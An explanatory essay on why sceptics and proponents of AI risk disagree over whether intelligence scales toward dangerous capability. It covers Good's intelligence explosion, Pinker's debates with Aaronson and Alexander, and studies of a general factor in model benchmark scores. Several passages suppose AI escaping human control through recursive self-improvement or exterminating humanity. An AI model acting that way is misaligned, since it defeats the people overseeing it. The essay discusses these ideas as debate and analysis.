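# Why AI risk sceptics and proponents disagree about whether intelligence scales toward dangerous capability

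## The argument from intelligence to danger, in four premises

Researchers, executives and politicians disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Proponents think AI capability is likely to grow to that level, an outcome that many of them dread. Sceptics reject at least one premise of the argument for that conclusion, though they don't all reject the same one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. This is slightly oversimplified, since some people expect very capable machines and no disaster, but much of the disagreement is about capability.

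### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic short form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

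Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building this machine early. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the famous passage almost always leave out both this hopeful claim and the condition that the machine be docile, which reflects Good's fear. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. Good had lost confidence that people could control the machines, though he had not lowered his estimate of what the machines could do.

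The definition leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and on that question Good relied on a guess about cost. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, supposed that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times as much, and a baby Newton only a small percentage more. People could educate the baby Newton, teach it about its own construction and have it design a larger and cheaper successor. He offered no calculation for these steps. He guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978, and later thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. The argument does not depend on a date, so the missed dates do not refute it, but they are a reason to distrust his intuition about cost.

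### The same hope and fear in 2026

In a video of 10 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he expected cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness to end in less than a decade, and an "age of miracles" if "we do this right", according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. The video was part of the pitch for Anthropic's stock-market listing, which is some reason to discount his timeline.

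Twelve days later Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, "is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang thought models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI does the research that improves the next AI. In a longer extract from the same post, published in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang also expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. He did not think a loss of control inevitable, and asked the industry to leave its "default path".

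Wang was reacting to a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge developed the proof with the company's model Claude, and two organisations behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs step by step, certified it within a day. The formal proof runs to about 17 million lines, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it. This is very strong evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, but the two sides disagree about how much it shows about biology, war or running a company.

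### How developers train and test a language model

Claude and its rivals are language models. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage, a program runs the model over text, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. The usual penalty for each guess is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual token. The penalty is 0 for *p* = 1, 0.69 for *p* = 0.5 and about 3 for *p* = 0.05. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over trillions of tokens. The model learns as much grammar and chemistry as helps it predict the next token, without anyone programming in the rules.

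Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass certain checks. A scorer grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is what a model uses when it answers, and a developer can raise it by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. Scaling means raising compute, data or model size while keeping the method broadly the same.

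Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, to test what a model can do. They run the model inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

### The four premises

Good's passage and Wang's post both depend on something like the following.

1. *One quantity.* "Intelligence" names something that a system can have more or less of across tasks.
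2. *Scaling suffices.* More compute and data produce more of it, and no essential mechanism is missing.
3. *No stop at human level.* Progress continues past the human level, and may speed up once AI does AI research.
4. *Intelligence gives power.* A system with much more of it can do much more in the world, including great harm.

If someone gives each premise a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So a person can find each premise likely and still think at least one is probably false. This figure covers only one route to danger, and there are others.

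The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known critic of the one-quantity premise. Wang's argument relies heavily on that premise. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) describes how Wang looked back to December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to do very well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school pupils. He reasoned that the hardest AIME problems take more intellectual ability than most engineers or business people ever need at work, so models must have lacked the know-how, context and practical execution for that work. He thinks that two years of progress in coding and cybersecurity have confirmed this.

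The inference from the exam alone is weak. Most engineers also can't multiply twenty-digit numbers, and the pocket calculator's skill at it carried over to nothing else. The later progress is better evidence, but developers also trained models on coding directly, so it could reflect either a general ability or a collection of particular ones. Even optimists disagree about this kind of evidence. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two or three years, by which he means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, including original thought. Yet according to 程 (2026), *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese article on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he dismisses high scores on AIME and similar fixed tests as the optimisation of narrow tasks. He would rather give a system only the science known before 1901 and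 see whether it arrives at Einstein's papers of 1905.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the prominent dissenter on scaling. He thinks language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence. There is little doubt that resources have grown. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian summary of an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, gives his estimate that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. Compute per dollar rose about 1.5 times a year, and the efficiency of training algorithms rose three to six times a year. Even the lower figures multiply to 4.5 times a year, or more than a millionfold over ten years. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars of compute today might come to cost a thousand dollars.

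Genewein does not conclude that scaling will be enough. He cites shortages of good data, diminishing returns, and abilities in which current models remain limited, such as continual learning and inventing new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether existing designs can develop these abilities. In 1962, Good had already imagined a disappointing outcome in which machines would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information and would translate and write poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. A sceptic who thinks language models have one may still expect some other method to surpass it, so this doubt concerns the timing more than the final outcome.

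In a footnote, Good gave a simple argument for the premise that progress does not stop at human level. The human head may be about as large as it can be without making the body top-heavy, and the neuron about as small as it can be without too much noise, but limits of this sort do not apply to machines. Good also noted that a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as businesses and countries can, but he did not find this counter-argument persuasive.

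The further claim that progress will speed up needs more support than the absence of a barrier, and the philosopher David Thorstad is among those who doubt it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, says that something like this has begun. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he attributes his company's faster pace to AI that helps develop the next models under human oversight. He is explaining his own firm's success, however, and the gains he describes could still level off. Genewein adds a route that does not require any single system to become more intelligent. On his more cautious estimate, the number of AI agents that the available compute can run could rise more than a thousandfold by 2030, and a very large number of fast, human-level workers might amount to a form of superintelligence if coordination problems did not hold them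 back too much.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the remaining step, from intelligence to power. Wang called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann Hypothesis. That may be a fair ranking of intellectual difficulty, but a bomb also requires enriched uranium or plutonium and the plant to make it, however clever the designer. Proponents reply that a sufficiently clever system would find ways to get what it needs, through people or through routes nobody has considered. Mowshowitz takes that view, and he describes an opposing group who expect much more advanced AI but think the practical value of extra intelligence "will cap out". In a note at the end of Good's 1962 essay, an editor already raised this objection, warning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need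 a very long time to make headway. Wang partly concedes the point by naming experimentation among the remaining gaps, since experiments take time and equipment regardless of the experimenter's intelligence.

### What the hopes depend on

Hassabis has long described his plan as two steps, first solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The second step is an optimistic version of the power premise. The prediction that AI will cure diseases needs much the same support as the prediction that it will cause a catastrophe, and it meets objections at the same points in the argument.

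NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?* sets out several of these objections to Amodei's forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the cardiologist Eric Topol question whether current systems have the causal reasoning that steady medical breakthroughs would require. If they lack it, and scaling will not supply it, then both the breakthroughs and a machine that escapes human control are further off. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such predictions "complete BS" and said his company had looked at around 50 AI firms and 10,000 compounds, and that none of the firms had independently produced a working drug. That record covers only past systems, and the stronger industry argument is about how much power intelligence gives, because laboratory work, trials and approval take up much of the 10 to 12 years that a new drug needs. At that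 pace, a molecule that an AI found in November 2026 would reach patients between 2036 and 2038, too late for Amodei's "less than a decade".

The match between hopes and fears is not exact. Some of the medical hope survives even if general intelligence is a myth, because AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins without being able to do much else. Some of the danger survives too, because mass surveillance and automated weapons do not require an intelligence explosion. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted by Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming, so she must reject at least one of the first three premises, but she still fears what authoritarian people will do with the software.

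Other people expect AI to become very capable without causing catastrophe. According to Africanews, accelerationists, whose best-known figure is the investor Marc Andreessen, believe that technological advance is inevitable and fundamentally good for society. The benefits they expect depend on the power premise, so they can hardly reject it outright. They have to deny either that the power to do harm would exceed people's defences or that any human or machine would use it to do harm. A system's goals are a separate question from its capability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

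## Is intelligence one quantity? Pinker against Aaronson and Alexander

When Wang reasons from a mathematics contest to engineering and business, he assumes all three draw on one ability. Pinker thinks this assumption is mistaken and underlies the fear of superintelligence. He has defended his view at length against two bloggers, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, in 2022, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander in 2026. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which an AI exterminates humanity.

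The 2022 exchange grew out of emails about the blunders of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's reply and Pinker's answer. Pinker allows from the start that a machine can match or exceed a natural system while working in a different way, as aeroplanes do. But he doubts that there is a single general ability in which machines could surpass people.

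### Pinker's argument from goals

Pinker finds most descriptions of AGI either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way" is circular because it leaves "smarter" undefined. The mystical descriptions treat AGI as a power to solve any problem. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", where using information means performing computations that reflect logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities.

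1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. The same strategy can be intelligent for one goal or environment and stupid for another.
3. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
4. So there will be no superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets".

Sceptics are not alone in using this definition. According to a comment on the exchange reproduced by the blog New Savanna, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, used nearly the same words decades earlier. The trouble comes in the second step of the argument, which Pinker illustrates with basketball. A strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that suits professional rules may fail under college rules. Andrew Gauthier, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that this confuses a strategy with the system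 that produces it. One player can work out what to do under either set of rules. A good player is probably also better than a bad one at secretly losing on purpose, since that takes the same understanding of the game.

Let *p*(*x*, *g*, *e*) stand for how well a system *x* attains a goal *g* in an environment *e*. Pinker is right that it makes no sense to ask for *p*(*x*) alone. But if *p*(A, *g*, *e*) is greater than *p*(B, *g*, *e*) for every goal and environment on a very long list, then A is better than B across the whole list, and we can establish this without defining intelligence apart from goals. The third step is true if it only means that performance always depends on a goal and an environment. Read that way, it gives no reason to expect different systems to do best at different goals, which the conclusion requires.

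The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results, do not rescue the inference. They show that if every logically possible problem counts equally, no learning method does better on average than any other. Nearly all of those problems are noise, with no pattern for any learner to find. The problems people care about arise in a world with regularities, which Pinker's own definition mentions, and a system that exploits those regularities well can have an advantage across many goals.

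It would support Pinker if a machine could get better at one goal only by getting worse at another. Bicycles have this trade-off, since the features that suit a race track are a handicap on a mountain. Whether AI systems have it depends on how developers build and train them, not on how intelligence is defined. Pinker seems to have expected something like it in 2022, when he asked why anyone would not simply build the best translator, driverless vehicle or babysitter, and who would care whether the best driver was also good with children. Language models have not developed that way so far. In his reply of October 2026, Alexander points out that the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

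Pinker's charge that AGI is circular or mystical also has at least two answers. In a comment on Aaronson's blog, the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed calling a system generally intelligent, in a useful sense, if it could be an above-average worker in 80% of professions, beginning with jobs that people can do remotely. This definition is neither circular nor mystical, although its threshold is arbitrary and it measures usefulness. Pinker had also written that no logician had ever specified what general intelligence would ideally consist of. Another reader, John Lawrence Aspden, offered AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Aspden granted that no computer can run AIXI and that it is not part of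 the world it acts on, but he expected workable approximations to exist.

Hutter and Shane Legg later turned the same idea into a score. It adds up a system's performance over all computable environments, weighting each by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. So an ability that is always relative to goals can still yield a single number once the weights are chosen. Different weights can reverse the order of two systems unless one of them is better in every environment. New Savanna quotes another commenter who thought Pinker's definition reasonable but complained that it provides no meaningful way to rank intelligences, which is a fair complaint for systems with mixed strengths.

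### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. He instead offered the example of an AI that does whatever Albert Einstein would do in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting from the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it would have done a thousand years of thinking at Einstein's peak.

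If thinking is a form of computation, such a machine is possible in principle, because it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Aaronson did not expect anyone to build AI this way. He offered the example as an existence proof, because nearly everybody would call the machine superintelligent and it would break no known law of nature. He then added von Neumann, Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all equally fast and able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. If these simulated minds would soon be the predominant intellectual force on earth, he argued, then superintelligence is possible in principle and building it is an engineering problem. He granted that someone could accept all this and still think that AI had so far made no progress towards superintelligence.

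Aaronson's example increases only the speed of thinking, which has an ordinary unit, and leaves its quality unchanged, so it doesn't assume that intelligence is one quantity.

Pinker replied that Aaronson had only put off defining the word. If intelligence is a set of mechanisms rather than a substance that Einstein had a lot of, it isn't clear that a faster Einstein would be superintelligent, because "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He was unimpressive on quantum physics, and in politics he believed that only a world government could prevent humanity from destroying itself. A sped-up Bertrand Russell would just take less time to recommend that America threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it submitted to such a government.

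These cases show that Einstein was not brilliant at everything, which counts against the idea that intelligence is one quantity. They are much weaker evidence against Aaronson's conclusion. Mateus Araújo, another of Aaronson's readers, remarked that nobody requires a superintelligence to be perfect in every field, and that coming up with relativity in a couple of hours would be enough for him. Aaronson's example also includes other people, whose strengths cover some of Einstein's gaps.

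Pinker also answered that a constant speed-up is of little use in searching for theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. Suppose that a theory is a string of *n* bits and that a scientist tries every string. There are 2^*n* strings of that length, and a thousand is roughly 2^10, so a scientist who works a thousand times faster can search theories only about ten bits longer in the same time. Pinker argued that a scientist needs the ability to look in the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, which speed does not supply. He added that experiments would still run only as fast as the physical world allows.

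Aaronson called this a switch, because he had first assumed a machine with all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories and only then made it faster. His reply is correct as far as it goes, since such a machine running a thousand times faster would find in one year whatever Einstein could have found in a thousand.

It is unclear how much more Einstein would discover if he thought a thousand times faster. Suppose that, even with his shortcuts, each discovery takes twice as much thought as the one before. Then a thousandfold speed-up yields only about ten more discoveries in the same time, since 2^10 is 1,024, and Pinker's exponential reappears in the thought required from one discovery to the next. Nobody knows whether discoveries get harder at anything like this rate, and ten more on the scale of relativity would still transform physics. Aaronson accepted that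 Einstein might have produced little more even with a thousand years and all of modern knowledge, but he considered this a radical view that nobody should adopt by default.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who works with Gary Marcus, came close to adopting it. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected atoms and Darwinian evolution, and expected thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He thought a sped-up Einstein would have finished his great papers of 1905 in a day and general relativity within a week, but nobody can be confident about what would have followed. New Savanna compares research to mining diamonds. A robot that digs a thousand times faster than a miner is very valuable on the right kind of rock but useless in the middle of Vermont, and Einstein may have exhausted his deposit by early middle age.

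Davis argues persuasively that speed and genius are different. But he concedes that a machine could do a decade's worth of the century's best physics in about a week, which most people would find alarming enough. His diamond comparison is also less convincing when applied to thousands of different thinkers who start from different places and have a century of new physics to work on.

Davis objected more generally to treating intelligence as a scalar, a property that a single number can describe. He saw little reason to think that what made Austen exceptional had anything in common with what made Ramanujan exceptional. Aaronson answered that he cared about what would happen, not about the word "intelligence". In his example, datacentres run a billion processes, each with the insight of a leading mathematician or physicist, and all important intellectual work moves to machines.

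In a comment on his own post, Aaronson went further and supposed, for the sake of argument, that every AI remains confined to a narrow goal, such as proving the Riemann Hypothesis, making a hit romantic comedy or writing a popular book on cognitive science. If people could train an AI to beat the best humans at any such goal, he argued, the situation would already be unprecedented. He thus accepted, for the sake of argument, Pinker's view that there are many intelligences, and imagined a separate machine for each. Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, though it also does a great deal besides mathematics.

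### Horsepower and the rating of a car

Pinker is not a critic of IQ tests, and in his June essay he exempted *g* from his attack on general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use *g*, a single variable, to capture much of that shared variation. Pinker described it as the combined result of many things that make a brain efficient, such as cortical thickness and the speed at which nerves transmit signals. He wrote that *g* is a meaningful variable but not a mechanism, much as "horsepower" is meaningful but does not explain how cars move.

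In a second round in July, Pinker again defended *g* as a measure of differences among people but compared it to the overall rating of a car. New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) is sympathetic to Pinker and connects his attitude with his research on regular and irregular verbs, which is entirely about the details of the mechanism.

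*g* is like a car's overall rating, which might combine scores for reliability, comfort and fuel economy. The rating gives a buyer useful information, but it isn't a part of the car that a mechanic could improve. It also makes sense only for fairly similar vehicles, and not for a submarine, for example. Similarly, psychologists calculate *g* from differences among people, whose brains share one basic plan, so it may not mean anything for a machine with a different plan.

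Pinker's comparison is a weaker objection, however, to the idea of a machine that is better in every respect. If a new car beats an old one on every component, it gets the higher rating under any positive weights. The order depends on the weights only when the new car is better on some components and worse on others, such as more comfortable but less reliable. And someone who doesn't know how an engine works can still use horsepower to predict which of two similar cars will win a race. A variable can therefore be useful for forecasting without explaining anything, and people who forecast AI mostly want such a variable for that purpose.

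The writer Hanania later suggested to Pinker that weak objections to *g* had primed people to believe in a linear scale of intelligence spanning species and machines. This may partly explain why the scale feels natural, but it isn't evidence that the scale is wrong. Alexander draws the opposite lesson from *g*, citing studies that find a similar factor among rats and primates and in the test scores of AI models. He concludes that the pattern is not unique to humans.

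### The open letters of 2026

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined because he considered such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He stood by his description of most doom scenarios as preposterous. The first of his four arguments against superintelligence repeated his 2022 position. Believers, he wrote, treat intelligence as an amount of power that they can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to AI and finally to omniscience. He argued that any intelligent system is instead a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment.

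According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report in The Decoder, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. In 2022 he had already conceded that the new models refuted his intuitions about what very large networks could do. The admission doesn't undermine his account of intelligence, since a mechanism can work better than anyone expected, but it does weaken the forecasts he drew from that account. In the 2022 essay, he thought it significant that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief except as a demonstration, and he attributed this to its lack of any way to represent intentions. People later used models for both jobs, though developers had not added a separate component for intentions.

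In the same report, Pinker does take seriously the dangers of bioterrorism, cyber attacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. These fit his view, since each arises from particular abilities and needs its own safeguards.

Alexander replied on 6 October that his case requires only common sense. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point models will become more intelligent than people. The comparison between models is about as solid as such a comparison can be, because the later model is better at practically everything. The claim that models will pass people needs more support, because a series can rise forever without passing a given level, as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on never reach 1. Alexander accepts that progress will level off somewhere, but says nobody has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just below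 people. This part of the argument is about scaling and no longer depends on what "intelligent" means.

He also considers the "spikiness" of AI, meaning that it is far better than people at some things and worse at others. He argues that if AI keeps improving, it should eventually exceed people even at what it does relatively badly. This holds only if the weak skills improve too. Suppose people score 100 on each of two skills, and a model scores 150 on one and 60 on the other. Its average can rise from 105 to 130 while the weak skill stays at 60. Alexander's evidence that skills tend to rise together makes this less likely, but can't rule it out for a skill that the tests don't measure.

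### The supersized machines

Alexander answered Pinker's more philosophical point with a 2017 mock paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues pretended to prove that no machine could be larger than a human being. Their mock argument was that size is not one quantity, because some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, a snake may be many feet long but only inches high, and a bubble has a large surface with almost nothing in it. They concluded that it is unsophisticated to call one thing bigger than another, and that people who fear large machines are confused. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person, and Alexander says that words such as "big" are ambiguous in close cases but perfectly usable in extreme ones.

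Pinker's 2022 argument does infer impossibility from vagueness, and the parody refutes that inference. It is less effective against the rest of his view. A cruise ship exceeds a person in length, height, volume and mass, so every reasonable measure of size ranks the ship as larger, whereas whether people or current models do better still depends on the task. Even the ship's greater size doesn't let it do everything a person can, such as go through a doorway. The parody also assumes that engineers know how to make things larger, but whether they know how to increase intelligence in the same way is part of the dispute.

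Pinker (2026) replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, noting that Alexander had put the probability that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, reports that Pinker called such estimates "moods with decimal points" and that he still regards intelligence as a mechanism, not an elixir. Robbins also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. Robbins responds to Alexander's fear of a machine much smarter than people by asking, "Smarter at what?" Alexander could answer with a list of tasks, and if the list is long enough, his argument loses little without the word "smarter".

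### What "smarter" leaves out

But he could no longer say how much smarter. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, a December 2026 essay from Notes from the Circus, takes up this problem. Its main example is a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it, and that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially. "Linearly" is meaningful here only if intelligence lies on a scale with equal steps, and the essay argues that nobody has shown that it does.

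If four successive models have the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, replacing each score *s* with 2^*s* gives 2, 4, 8 and 16. Both sets of scores put the models in the same order, but progress is steady on the first and exponential on the second. If order is all that anyone has established, the question of whether intelligence is growing exponentially has no answer. Pinker complained in 2022 about people who likened the growth of AI to the spread of an infection. The spread of an infection doesn't have this measurement problem, because infected people can be counted.

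The objection that intelligence has no general scale is more of a problem for claims about an intelligence explosion than for the basic worry about dangerous machines. A proponent can state that worry in terms of particular tasks, such as breaking into a network or planning a campaign of persuasion, and many tasks can be measured in their own units, such as hours of work, error rates or money. Saying that a machine is better than people at nearly every task requires no general scale, and such a machine is enough for Aaronson's picture of a world in which people have become intellectual spectators.

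Outperforming people at nearly every task may not be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a system that beat them at 95 tasks out of 100 might still lack the one skill that a particular disaster requires. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* objects to a comparison that Bostrom has used, in which people would stand to a superintelligence as gorillas now stand to people. The essay argues that popular versions go from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to able to pursue a future of its own choosing, without justifying either step.

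An AI could also be dangerous without being broadly capable, a point sceptics mention less often. Joshua Zelinsky, commenting on Aaronson's blog in 2022, observed that an AI that couldn't write a novel or make a careful political calculation might be just as dangerous if it could do one sufficiently destructive thing. He admitted that his example, self-replicating nanotechnology, was silly. But on Pinker's own account, in which each goal has a separate intelligence, a machine could be excellent at causing harm even if it were mediocre at everything else.

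## Is there a general factor in AI test scores?

Alexander's reply to Pinker relied partly on studies that find something like *g* in AI models' test scores. Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of differences among people but denies that it is a mechanism. Researchers have calculated the same statistic for language models and usually find it stronger than in people, but its cause is less clear.

### How to extract a general factor

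Researchers start with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a coding test and a mathematics test count equally, and then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns. A correlation of 1 means that scores on the two tests rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. In people, correlations between test scores are nearly always positive, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g* to explain why.

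Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component, and its share is its variance divided by the total variance of all the columns. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Some studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that allows for noise in each test, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

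If every pair of *k* tests has the same non-negative correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. That share is 20% for five uncorrelated tests and 60% for five tests that correlate at 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the usual share for people is 40–60%.

The share also depends on how much the test-takers differ. If a school gave a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test to children aged 4 to 16, the scores would correlate very strongly, mainly because older children do better at both. A collection of models released between 2019 and 2025 has much the same problem.

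### From half the variance to nine-tenths

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) analysed the scores of 77 open models on eight benchmarks. The models had been pretrained but not trained further. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second component put most weight on mathematics and code, and the third on programming. Within a family of models built by the same recipe at different sizes, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Either one general ability that grows with compute or many separate abilities that all grow with compute would produce this pattern.

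In the same year, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that they preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence. It resembled crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge, and they saw little evidence of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The AI researcher François Chollet makes a similar distinction between skill and intelligence.

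Most of those models are now obsolete, but the pattern has persisted. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) applied factor analysis to 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. Krakauer found 90% with 19 models and five benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI found only about half, using a more varied set of tests that included computer use and video. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that all the large benchmark weights in the first component were positive, so this component is also a kind of general capability.

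### Thomson's hundred skills

Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, so being good at one doesn't make a test-taker more likely to be good at another. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a score is the sum of the test-taker's levels in those 50 skills. Any two tests share about 25 skills. If each skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 50 and the two scores have a covariance of about 25, so their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5.

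With ten such tests, the first component would account for about 55% of the variance, in the middle of the human range. If each test drew on 80 of the 100 skills, the correlation would be 0.8 and the share 82%, close to several of the figures for AI. So a high share alone is not enough to show that the scores have a common cause.

In Thomson's model, the general factor still measures roughly the total of a test-taker's skills. But improving one skill raises only the scores that depend on it, whereas improving a real common ability would raise every score.

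Epoch AI draws much the same distinction between a "deep" and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, a single ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. AlphaGo fits the contingent world, since it played Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep world, since they learned to predict web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

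Developers also train their models on overlapping text from the internet, and they know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. If every large laboratory buys data for mathematics, coding and science, the richest laboratories will tend to do best on all three kinds of test. This would produce a general factor among models even if training on mathematics did not improve coding.

### Models of the same date and size

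The easiest of these explanations to test is that later models are better at everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The small gap between categories is some evidence of generality. But Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

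Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance above or below the line. The average correlation among the five benchmarks fell to 0.71, but every pair remained positively correlated, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Krakauer also looked at models released close together. Among seven models from April to September 2024, the share was again 77%, well above the share in shuffled data. So progress over time doesn't fully explain the general factor.

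Models released at the same time still differ in size and cost, however, and a company's flagship model should beat its cheaper one at most tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) removed the effect of parameter count from scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size accounts for only part of the correlation.

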